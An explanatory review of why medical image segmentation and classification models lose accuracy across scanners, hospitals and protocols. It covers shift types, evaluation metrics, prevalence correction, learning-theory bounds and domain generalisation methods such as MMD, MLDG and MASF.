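# Reliability of medical image segmentation and classification models across scanners, hospitals and imaging protocols

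## How images differ between hospitals and how a model's errors are measured

A segmentation model outlines a structure in a medical image, such as a tumour or the grey matter of the spinal cord. A classification model labels what the image shows, such as a melanoma or a harmless mole. Developers train both kinds of model on images that experts have outlined or labelled. Both tend to make more errors on images from a hospital, scanner or imaging protocol that was absent from the training data.

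This mismatch is usually called domain shift. A domain is a set of images with a shared origin, such as one hospital, one make of scanner or one public dataset. A model learns from images in the source domains and is then tested or used on images in the target domain. Few hospitals train their own models, so a hospital that acquires one is usually a target domain.

### What the models produce

A classification model takes a whole image and returns a score for each class. The scores add up to one, and people often read them as probabilities. A rule then turns the scores into a decision, either by picking the class with the highest score or by counting any score above a chosen value, the operating threshold, as a positive finding. A segmentation model does the same for every pixel, or for every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a scan, so its output is a map from which the outline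 can be drawn.

In *U-Net*, Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) described a segmentation network with a contracting path that condenses the image to capture context and an expanding path that restores the resolution, using fine detail copied from the contracting path. They trained it on very small datasets, including one of 20 partly annotated images. In *MS-DKC*, Khan, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) still count it among the most influential designs.

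*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a classification network whose layers compute corrections to their own input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A pretrained ResNet has already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. The developer then continues training it on medical images.

### Where the differences come from

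A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner sends radio pulses into tissue inside a strong magnetic field and records the signal that returns. The repetition time is the interval between pulses, the echo time is the delay before the scanner records the signal, and the flip angle is how far each pulse tips the tissue's magnetisation. Tissues recover from a pulse at different speeds, so changing any of these settings changes the contrast between them (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*).

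Scan settings vary widely between hospitals. *Spinal cord grey matter segmentation challenge* (Prados, Ashburner and colleagues, 2017) lists the settings used by four hospitals that all imaged the neck at the same field strength, 3 tesla. Repetition times ran from 23 to 700 milliseconds and flip angles from 7 to 35 degrees. The hospitals did not all use the same receiving coils, which affect noise and brightness across the image. Voxels measured between 0.25 and 0.5 mm across and 2.5 or 5 mm deep, and a larger voxel blends more tissue into a single value.

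MRI brightness also has no standard unit. According to *Impact of harmonization on the reproducibility of MRI radiomic features*, the values vary even with the same scanner, protocol and type of tissue. One cause is that operators can configure the machine for many different contrasts, which makes MRI useful but makes a reproducible scale practically impossible at present. *Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions* reports that simple rescaling of intensities generally cannot correct the differences. Giving every scan the same average brightness is therefore a partial fix at best.

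Computed tomography (CT) images are easier to compare between scanners because their values sit on a calibrated scale, the Hounsfield scale, with water at 0 and air at −1000. Some variation remains, partly because the scanner's software builds the image with a filter called the reconstruction kernel. *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* describes how sharp kernels bring out fine detail, while smooth ones suppress noise and improve tissue contrast. The choice of kernel can also change the measured values. *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, a study of chronic lung disease, reports median readings from −1045.5 to −990.0 Hounsfield units across four kernels. Readings also rose by about 7.8 units for each extra millimetre of slice thickness, though this correlation was fairly loose (r = 0.40).

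CT images also vary with radiation dose, which technicians set through the voltage and current of the X-ray tube. A lower dose means more noise and artefacts (*Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans*). Newer scanners remove much of that noise with neural networks. Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, warn that these networks can alter the resolution and the texture of the remaining noise, depending on dose, kernel and vendor. CT settings are still far more standardised than MRI settings. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is why the losses they measured after a change of scanner were smallest for CT and largest for MRI.

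Dermoscopy, the photography of skin through an illuminated magnifier, has different sources of variation. Polarised light shows deeper structures more often than ordinary light does, and some colours and patterns stand out under only one of the two. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (2020) contains images of both types. For *DERM12345* (2024), another public collection, dermatologists fitted polarised magnifiers to two models of iPhone and changed the angle when they had trouble focusing. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer* (2019) reports that classifiers that do well on images from high-resolution cameras in good light tend to be less accurate on phone pictures. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (2023) points out that a new camera system, or a body part missing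 from the training images, can be enough to cause a domain shift.

Much of the variation in tissue slides arises in the laboratory. Technicians cut and stain the specimen, then digitise it with a slide scanner, and each step differs between laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review, notes that such differences may mean little to an expert but still change a model's input considerably.

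### Four kinds of shift

A new hospital can differ from the old ones in more than its equipment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish the possible differences using three quantities: the patient's real anatomy Z, the image X, and the label or outline Y that the model should predict.

*Appearance shift*, which the paper calls acquisition shift, means that the same anatomy produces a different image, so P(X|Z) changes. The paper's example is a model trained to outline brain tumours on research scans from a 3-tesla machine and then given scans from an ordinary 1.5-tesla machine.

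*Population shift* means that the patients themselves differ, so P(Z) changes. If most of the research patients were old, younger patients' brains will differ from theirs in size and shape, even on the same scanner.

*Prevalence shift* is a change in how common each class is, P(Y). A developer might train a melanoma classifier on equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and a clinic where very few patients have melanoma might then use it.

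*Annotation shift* is a change in how the same image would be labelled, P(Y|X). For example, senior radiologists may have drawn the outlines at one centre and trainees at another, or two centres may use different grading scales.

Distinguishing these shifts matters because their remedies differ. Under pure population shift, a good predictor remains valid if the training patients cover the range of the new ones. Prevalence shift can be corrected once the new class frequencies are known. Appearance shift has many partial remedies, such as resampling to a common resolution and normalising the intensities. Annotation shift has no clear solution short of relabelling some of the images, since a model that reproduces one centre's labelling convention will be wrong by the other's. Castro and colleagues also describe a rarer fifth case, manifestation shift, in which a disease changes the anatomy differently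 in the two populations.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups differences in scanners, protocols and patients together as covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the probability of each label given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. That assumption looks doubtful for scanners. If the same shade represents grey matter at one hospital and white matter at another, the same patch of image needs a different label at each, so P(Y|X) has changed. The rest of the image might show which scanner produced it, but that is little help to a model with no training images from that scanner.

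Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once. *BenchMD* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, includes three collections of skin images: one from Spain, one from Austria and Australia, and one of smartphone pictures from Brazil. They cover different years and differ in how finely they divide the diagnoses. An appearance shift can also cause an annotation shift, because human readers may interpret the anatomy differently when the contrast of an MRI scan changes.

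### What a method may use from the target hospital

Methods against domain shift fall into three settings, according to the target data that each may use.

In domain generalisation, the developer trains a model on images from one or, more often, several source domains, without any images from the hospital where it will be used. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives two practical reasons for this restriction: privacy rules protect many medical images, and in real-time clinical use it is hard to collect enough target images beforehand.

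In domain adaptation, a model can be trained on images from the target hospital, usually without labels. This tailors the model to that hospital, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work well at another.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model on the same images it has to analyse. *Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (2025) explains that the purest form leaves the original training unchanged and so works with any trained model. Without labels, nothing shows when further adjustment has begun to do harm, and *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a generally reliable stopping rule as an open problem. The method in that paper keeps the model fixed and matches the brightness distribution of each target image to that of the source images before the model processes it. The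 paper classes this method as domain generalisation because training involves no target data, though it is close to test-time adaptation.

The standard experiment for domain generalisation is the leave-one-domain-out test. With four hospitals, the researcher trains a model on three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the target once. Li and colleagues do this with spinal cord scans. The baseline is pooled training, also called DeepAll or ERM, which is ordinary training on all the source images together.

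The test is fair only if the researcher does not use data from the held-out hospital to choose settings such as the length of training. Otherwise the experiment no longer tests generalisation. The average also comes from only four held-out hospitals. Because a held-out hospital may differ in its scanner, patients and annotators all at once, the result shows how much performance drops but does not identify the cause.

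### Measuring an outline

Suppose that an expert marks 100 voxels as grey matter. The model marks 90, and 80 of these are among the expert's 100. There are then 80 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP) and 20 false negatives (FN). Prados and colleagues define three measures of overlap:

- Dice score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/190 = 0.84
- Jaccard index = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 80/110 = 0.73
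- Conformity coefficient = 100 × (1 − (FP + FN)/TP) = 100 × (1 − 30/80) = 62.5

Sensitivity, the share of the expert's voxels that the model also marked, is 80/100, or 0.80. The share of all voxels labelled correctly would be a poor measure here because nearly all of the scan is background, so a model that marked nothing would score close to 100%.

All three overlap measures carry the same information for a single scan. The Jaccard index equals Dice / (2 − Dice), and Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, an international guide to choosing such measures, see no value in combining the two. For conformity, start from the definition of Dice and divide 2 by it:

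2/Dice = (2TP + FP + FN)/TP = 2 + (FP + FN)/TP

The ratio of errors to correct voxels is therefore 2/Dice − 2, and putting this into the definition of conformity gives

conformity = 100 × (3 − 2/Dice).

Conformity is zero at a Dice score of 2/3 and negative below that, where wrong voxels outnumber correctly marked ones. Li and colleagues report a mean Dice score of 0.50 and a mean conformity of −209 at one hospital, whereas the formula gives about −97 for a single scan with that Dice score. Conformity has no lower limit, so a few very bad scans can lower the mean a lot.

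Overlap scores do not show where the errors are, and an error of a given size lowers them more when the structure is small. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore recommend adding a measure of the boundary in most cases. The mean surface distance is the average distance from each point on the model's outline to the nearest point on the expert's, and from each point on the expert's to the nearest on the model's, normally in millimetres. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, which makes it sensitive to a single stray voxel.

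Surface distance and the Dice score are useful together because the same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one. If the model's outline lies 0.5 mm outside the expert's all the way round, the surface distance is 0.5 mm for a structure of any size. The Dice score is 0.99 for a disc with a radius of 50 mm and 0.78 for one with a radius of 2 mm.

### Measuring a diagnosis

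*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. If 50 of 1,000 skin lesions are melanomas, a model that labels every lesion benign is 95% accurate. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares it gets right within each class. This model gets 100% of the benign lesions and none of the melanomas right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it can be compared between hospitals, but Maier-Hein and colleagues caution that it can look too favourable when the rare class is the one that matters.

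The AUC does not depend on the operating threshold either, so it can hide a failure. *Sensitivity at a fixed threshold* is the share of diseased cases that score above a value chosen in advance. Suppose three patients with a disease score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is 1, and the sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%. If the scanner at another hospital halves all the scores, the AUC is still 1, but the sensitivity at the same threshold falls to 0%.

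*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's scores and observed frequencies. Of 100 lesions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should prove malignant. If only 60 do, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across bins of cases with similar scores, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If another 300 lesions fall in bins with no gap, the error is 100/400 × 0.2 = 0.05. The result depends on the choice of bins and the number of cases, so small differences between studies mean little.

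Prevalence shift makes a model miscalibrated even when the images look the same. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients correctly gives an image a 0.5 probability of disease. In a clinic with ten healthy patients for every ill one, the correct probability for an identical image is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 public classification tasks. They developed and validated models on one part of each dataset, then resampled another part until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Without correction, accuracy differed from its development value by up to 0.18, and the F1 score (the Dice formula applied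 to cases instead of voxels) by up to 0.46. Balanced accuracy and AUC gave reliable estimates throughout.

Recalibrating the scores with an estimate of the new class frequencies cut the share of wrong decisions in the two-class tasks by a quarter on average, without any new labelled images. The correction assumes that a given disease looks the same in images from both hospitals. That assumption held in the experiment, where both sets of images came from the same dataset, but a hospital with a different scanner would break it.

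## What theory can promise about a hospital the model has not seen

A hospital considering a model can usually find out how often the model errs on images like its training data. What the hospital can infer from that error rate about its own images depends on how they are related to the training data, and learning theorists have worked out what follows from different assumptions about that relationship.

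### A limit on the target error

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models that answer yes or no, and it holds for every model h in a chosen class, such as all networks of one design:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

A further term, omitted here, allows for estimating d from a limited number of images. It shrinks as that number grows.

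The *source error* is the share of cases that the model gets wrong at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

The *distance*, d/2, compares the images of the two domains. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on each hospital's images, and d/2 is the largest gap between the two hospitals' rates over all pairs of models. Counting disagreements requires no diagnoses, so unlabelled images are enough. Ben-David and colleagues estimate distances of this kind by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it can separate them perfectly, d/2 reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is useless, because it allows an error rate of 100%. This could easily happen when a scanner leaves a recognisable trace in every image.

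The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of the *best joint model*, the model in the class for which that sum is smallest. When λ is small, a single model can be accurate at both hospitals. If the two hospitals outline tumours by different conventions, no model can match both, and λ is large. Measuring λ requires labelled images from the target, and a developer who had enough of those could measure the model's own target error directly.

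The proof compares h with h*, the model with the lowest combined error at the source and target. At the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement at the target exceeds the rate at the source by at most d/2. At the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors. If the source error is 5%, d/2 is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

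Bounds calculated for real models are rarely so tight. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 bounds of this family. All but three contained a term that requires target labels, usually some version of λ. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on two tasks, one with digits and one with X-rays. By design, the labelling rule was the same in both domains, and every kind of target image could also occur at the source. All four bounds on the error rate still exceeded 100%. Some became informative once they used part of the training data for a preliminary round of training and counted only later changes to the network's weights as complexity. A real hospital may meet neither of the conditions built into these tasks. A new scanner can produce images unlike any in the training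 set, and no statistical test can confirm from unlabelled images that the labelling rule is unchanged.

### Whether the disease causes the image or the image causes the label

Knowing how the labels arose allows more specific conclusions. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not, because the disease determines both the result and the look of the lesion. Predicting the result from the image is therefore an *anticausal* task, from effect back to cause. An outline that a radiologist draws on a scan would change with the image, so segmentation is normally a *causal* task. Classifying skin images is anticausal when the label is melanoma confirmed by biopsy, but causal when the label is a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign" or "suspicious".

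The causal direction between image and label determines which shifts can occur. Prevalence shift occurs in anticausal tasks. Each disease still looks the same, so P(X|Y) stays fixed and Bayes' rule can correct the model. Population shift occurs in causal tasks, where the labelling rule P(Y|X) stays fixed and a good model needs no correction within the range of its training images. If the model is too simple to fit that whole range well, the developer can give more weight to the kinds of training images that are common at the target hospital.

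Manifestation shift is likewise anticausal and annotation shift causal, and nobody can correct either without strong assumptions. Appearance shift can occur in both directions.

Castro and colleagues also argue that, in a causal task, the distribution of images carries no information about the rule that turns an image into a label. Extra unlabelled scans should therefore do little, in principle, to help a segmentation model learn that rule, although they may make an imperfect model more stable in practice. The argument does not rule out using unlabelled scans to adjust a model to a new scanner's brightness.

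The causal direction between image and label is not always clear. A label taken from a radiology report may reflect the scan, a blood test or both. Selection is another complication. Doctors biopsy only suspicious lesions, so a collection with biopsy labels does not represent all the lesions in a clinic.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose that a developer trained a model where 10% of patients had a disease, and that a hospital where 40% have it now uses the model. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

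odds of disease given the image = likelihood ratio × odds of disease before seeing the image

The likelihood ratio, P(X|diseased) / P(X|healthy), is how many times more common an image is among diseased patients than among healthy ones, and it does not depend on prevalence. When prevalence rises from 10% to 40%, the prior odds rise from 10/90 to 40/60, a factor of six, so the hospital should multiply the model's odds by six. A score of 0.20 means odds of 1/4, which become 6/4, or a probability of 0.60. A score of 0.10, from an image that gives no evidence either way, becomes 0.40, the new prevalence. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores corresponds to 1/7, or about 0.14, on the old ones, so every image that scored between 0.14 and 0.5 changes from negative to positive.

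This works only if the original scores were calibrated, and neural network scores often are not. Godau and colleagues therefore fit the calibration and prevalence corrections together, on source images weighted by the ratio of new to old class frequencies. They found that the usual recalibration, which divides all the network's raw outputs by one number, could not undo a prevalence shift. Adding a separate constant for each class fixed this, even when the estimates of the new prevalence were slightly wrong. Such corrections seem to be rare. Of 53 papers that used the same public datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, still describes prevalence shift as insufficiently handled by common workflows.

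If only disease prevalence differs at a new hospital, a model's sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold stay the same, because each is measured within one class. A change in either is therefore a sign that something else differs too. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained and tested networks on three public sets of eye photographs in which between 26% and 56% of images showed glaucoma. When they moved a network from its own dataset to another, specificity dropped by an average of 0.364, to 0.506, and sensitivity by 0.105, to 0.726. Prevalence alone does not explain these drops, so adjusting for it with Bayes' rule could not have been enough to repair the models.

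### Why matching the features can backfire

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and a final layer turns those into a diagnosis. Many methods for handling domain shift train the network so that features from different hospitals are indistinguishable. This reduces the distance term of the bound, but it can cause errors when disease prevalence differs between hospitals.

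If the features have the same distribution at two hospitals, the final layer must label the same share of cases positive at both. Call this share q, and suppose that 10% of patients have the disease at one hospital and 40% at the other. A model that labels a share q positive when a share p is diseased gets at least |q − p| of the cases wrong. Therefore

sum of the two error rates ≥ |q − 0.10| + |q − 0.40| ≥ 0.30

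Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another have a disease, and a model calls the same share q of patients positive at both. The model's error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 0.30, the difference between the disease rates. With q = 0.25, the best possible result is an error rate of 15% at each hospital. With q = 0.10, the model can be perfect at the first hospital, but at the second it finds at most 10 of every 40 diseased patients. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general form of this bound for any two groups of people. If the shares of positive calls differ by g, the same argument gives a minimum total error of 0.30 − g.

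Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, relate the errors directly to how well the features match:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between label frequencies − distance between features)²

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The result applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. The bound is loose, since for perfectly matched features and prevalences of 10% and 40% it gives a minimum of about 0.046, while the direct argument gives 0.30.

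Matching can fail even when prevalence is equal. In an example from the same paper, each image is a single number. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target images are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every image correctly in both domains. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value matches the two sets, so that both fill the range from 0 to 1. But the source positives are then in the upper half and the target positives in the lower half, so any rule that classifies every source image correctly gets every target image wrong. Matching has reduced the distance between the domains to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1, and nobody would notice the rise without target labels.

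Zhao and colleagues saw a milder form of this with images of handwritten digits and house numbers, whose class frequencies differ between datasets. Accuracy on the target dataset rose during the first few iterations of matching, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source dataset kept improving.

One remedy is to match the features within each diagnosis instead of overall, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes. Without target labels, the developer must guess the diagnosis for each target image. If the disease is more common at one hospital than the other, a useful model also cannot have features that match both within each diagnosis and overall. Let f₁ and f₀ be the distributions of features among diseased and healthy patients, the same at both hospitals. If 10% of patients have the disease at one hospital and 40%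 at the other, the overall distributions are 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₀ and 0.4f₁ + 0.6f₀. These are equal only if f₁ = f₀, and then the features carry no information about the disease. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes a general result of this kind, again for groups of people.

### Equal accuracy at the source, different behaviour at the target

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data. These models may behave differently elsewhere.

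Ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random seed used for the final stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new camera's test set was smaller (287 images, against 3,712), but the difference in variation remained after accounting for this (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration curves for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different curves for the new one. Ten classifiers of skin conditions also varied in accuracy within particular skin types, although chance could explain most of that variation.

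Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts. Doctors often draw ink marks around lesions they suspect, and a model that uses the marks is more accurate on the source images, so training consistently favours the shortcut. In an underspecified problem, the candidate models perform equally well on the source data, so which one the developer gets depends on chance. Some of them may work well at the target hospital.

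More validation at the source cannot identify which models will fail at a new hospital. The Ben-David bound cannot do so either, because d and λ are the same for every model in the class, so two models with equal source error get the same limit on their error at the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, such as testing on images from another device, testing on deliberately altered images, or reporting results separately for each group of patients. Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, compares the role of such tests to that of crash tests in the car industry.

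### Guarantees for hospitals that supplied no images

In domain generalisation the developer has no target images, so even the distance d is unknown. Any guarantee, including Li and colleagues' error bound for linear-dependency training, must then come from an assumption about how hospitals resemble one another. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a standard way to obtain such guarantees fails when new domains can be of any kind. It works for linear models if there are enough training domains and the data in each class follow a normal distribution in every domain.

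Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume instead that the training hospitals are a random sample of all hospitals, and that some single model is acceptable at every one of them. They ask how many hospitals a developer must sample to get a model acceptable at nearly all the others. Their training method minimises the worst error at any sampled hospital, whereas pooled training minimises the average. This matters because a model with an average error of 25% could be perfect at three quarters of hospitals and wrong on every case at the rest.

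The number of hospitals needed is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class of models can label in every possible way. For a large neural network, this upper bound could be millions of hospitals. The number actually needed may be far smaller, and it is very small if the hospitals are all alike, but a developer would have to know already that they are alike.

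Testing a finished model is less demanding, but still requires more than most studies allow for. If a model passes at four randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 53% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the model must pass at 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure.

Hospitals that contribute data are rarely a random sample. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, do not assume that they are, and consider models trained at large research hospitals for use in remote clinics. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the training data need not be any guide to the clinic if all the training hospitals are identical and the clinic is very different. They prove a relative guarantee instead. Among the models in the class whose error is below a set limit at every training hospital, one does worst at the clinic. With enough data,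 the developer can find a model that does almost as well there as that one, or better. The guarantee is strong if all the models below the limit work at the clinic and empty if one of them fails badly there, so underspecification directly limits it.

The data needed for the strict version grow in proportion to the number of training hospitals, k, times the VC dimension. If the surviving models may exceed the limit at a small share γ of the hospitals, 1/γ replaces k, which greatly reduces the data needed when there are many hospitals. A small labelled sample from the clinic does not reduce the worst-case requirement until it is about large enough to train a model by itself. These are worst cases over all possible hospitals, so a few dozen labelled scans could still help at a particular one.

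Dwork and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, in certain formal settings, methods that look for features common to all domains cannot fundamentally improve on pooled training. Those settings are simplified, so experiments are needed to show whether such methods help with real scanners and patients.

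## Training methods that seek features common to all hospitals

Pooled training ignores which hospital each image came from. Most methods for domain generalisation use that information to make the network's features depend on the disease and as little as possible on the hospital. They all assume that what the source hospitals have in common will also hold at a new hospital.

The methods below start from a network with a feature extractor followed by a classifier that gives each class a probability. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. It is 0 when p = 1 and 0.69 when p = 0.5. In segmentation, the same loss applies to each pixel.

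### Contrastive alignment: matching images of the same class

Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017), in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, train on pairs of images from different domains. Both images pass through the same feature extractor, and D is the distance between the two resulting sets of features. The loss for the pair is

- ½D² if the images belong to the same class
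- ½ max(0, m − D)² if they belong to different classes

The margin m is the distance beyond which images from two different classes count as far enough apart. With m = 1, two melanomas from different hospitals at a distance of 0.6 add 0.18 to the loss, and training pulls them together. A melanoma and a mole at the same distance add 0.08, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1. The full objective is a weighted sum of this contrastive loss and the classification loss.

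The method compares single images because Motiian and colleagues first designed it for domain adaptation with very few labelled target images. A few images are not enough to estimate a distribution, but even one labelled image can be paired with every source image. For domain generalisation, they sum the loss over every pair of source domains. The number of image pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so they pick pairs at random if there are too many.

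This method uses the labels to decide which pairs move together, so it avoids the failure described in the last section, where matching aligned one hospital's positives with the other's negatives. It avoids this only for the source hospitals, because the loss does not constrain the features of melanomas from other hospitals.

### Maximum mean discrepancy: matching whole hospitals

Another option is to compare hospitals as wholes, without using the diagnoses. Comparing their average features is not enough, because two hospitals can have the same average and very different spreads. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages in a much larger space, the kernel space, where the average also reflects the spread and shape of the distribution. Nobody has to compute positions in that space. A kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two images' features are, is enough:

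MMD² = average k within hospital A + average k within hospital B − 2 × average k between A and B

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which equals 1 when the features are identical and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows.

Suppose hospitals A and B have two images each, and each image has a single feature, with values 0 and 1 at A and 2 and 3 at B. Within each hospital, the average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.61 + 0.61)/4 = 0.80, counting each image's similarity to itself. Between the hospitals, the four similarities are 0.14, 0.01, 0.61 and 0.14, with an average of 0.22. So MMD² = 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. If training moves B's features to 0 and 1, MMD² falls to zero. MMD² can be above zero even when both hospitals have the same average feature. For example, it is 0.35 when the features are −1 and 1 at one hospital and 0 and 0 at the other.

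*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) credits the measure to Gretton and colleagues (2012), who proposed several ways to estimate it. The version in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) leaves out each image's similarity to itself, which removes a bias in small samples. This version gives 0.77 for the first example.

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) prepares for unseen domains by reducing the variance of kernel averages across the source domains. It models domains as random draws from a population, much as Dwork and colleagues do when they work out how many hospitals a developer needs. In a neural network, the developer adds the average MMD² over all pairs of source hospitals to the classification loss. This term ignores diagnoses, so when disease prevalence differs between hospitals, it creates the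 conflict described earlier.

### Meta-learning: holding out a hospital at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, leave the features alone and change the training procedure. Their method, MLDG, adapts an earlier one called MAML, which prepares a model to learn a new task from a few examples. As *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) points out, MLDG has to manage with no examples at all from the new domain. Each training step rehearses the move to a new hospital:

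1. Split the source hospitals at random, for example into two for training and one held out.
2. Compute the loss F on the two training hospitals, and take a trial step from the current weights θ to θ′ = θ − α∇F(θ), where α is the step size.
3. Compute the loss G of the trial model on the held-out hospital.
4. Go back to θ and change it so as to reduce F(θ) + βG(θ′), where β sets the importance of the held-out hospital.

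For a small trial step, the quantity in step 4 is approximately

F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ)

The first two terms are equivalent to pooled training with different weights for the hospitals. The last term favours parameters at which the gradients agree, so that a change that helps the training hospitals also helps the held-out one. Suppose a model has one parameter, α = 0.1 and F has a gradient of 2. The trial step lowers G by about 0.6 if G has a gradient of 3, but raises it by about 0.6 if the gradient is −3, and the objective penalises this increase.

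In *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*, Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019) argue that the classification loss on the held-out hospital gives too little control over the features, because it depends only on the class probabilities. Their method, MASF, keeps the random split and the trial step but replaces this loss with two that act on the features.

The *global loss* compares which classes the model tends to confuse at each hospital. For each class, MASF averages the features of a hospital's images and passes the average through the classifier, with a setting that makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, the average melanoma features might be classified as 70% melanoma and 30% mole at a training hospital, but 50% each at the held-out one. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over both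 directions. It is 0.085 in this example and would be zero if the two sets were identical.

The *local loss* is a form of contrastive alignment over images from all the source hospitals. Dou and colleagues found in early tests that applying it directly to the features restricted them too much, so they first transform the features with a small extra network. For mild shifts they use a contrastive loss like that of Motiian and colleagues. For severe shifts they use a triplet loss, which requires an image to be closer by a set margin to an image of its own class than to one of another class, but does not require all images of a class to map to the same point.

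An experiment on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches tested the rehearsal and the two feature losses separately and together. Average accuracy on the unseen style was 71.7% with pooled training, 72.5% with the rehearsal alone, 73.9% with the two feature losses alone, and 75.2% with all three. The feature losses therefore contributed more than the rehearsal.

Dou and colleagues also segmented brain tissue in MRI scans from four clinical centres. MASF raised the average Dice score at the unseen centre by 0.002 to 0.013 over pooled training. At the centre with the poorest images, having a suitable hospital among the sources mattered far more than the training method. Models trained at one other centre scored 0.735, 0.763 or 0.884, depending on the centre, while pooled training on all three reached 0.886 and MASF 0.895. A model trained on the unseen centre's own scans scored 0.943,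 so MASF closed about a sixth of the gap left by pooled training.

### Gradient alignment when hospitals cannot share images

All these methods need images from several hospitals in one place. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Constrained Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*, avoid this with federated learning, in which each hospital computes a gradient on its own images and sends only that to a central server. Normally the server averages the gradients and sends back the result. Here, if the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two hospitals point in conflicting directions (g₁·g₂ < 0), the server first moves each towards the other:

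g₁ becomes g₁ − 2λ(g₁ − g₂)

Tian and colleagues interpret each hospital's gradient as that hospital's average in a kernel space, so making the gradients more similar reduces a kind of MMD. This aim resembles that of MLDG, which also encourages gradients to agree.

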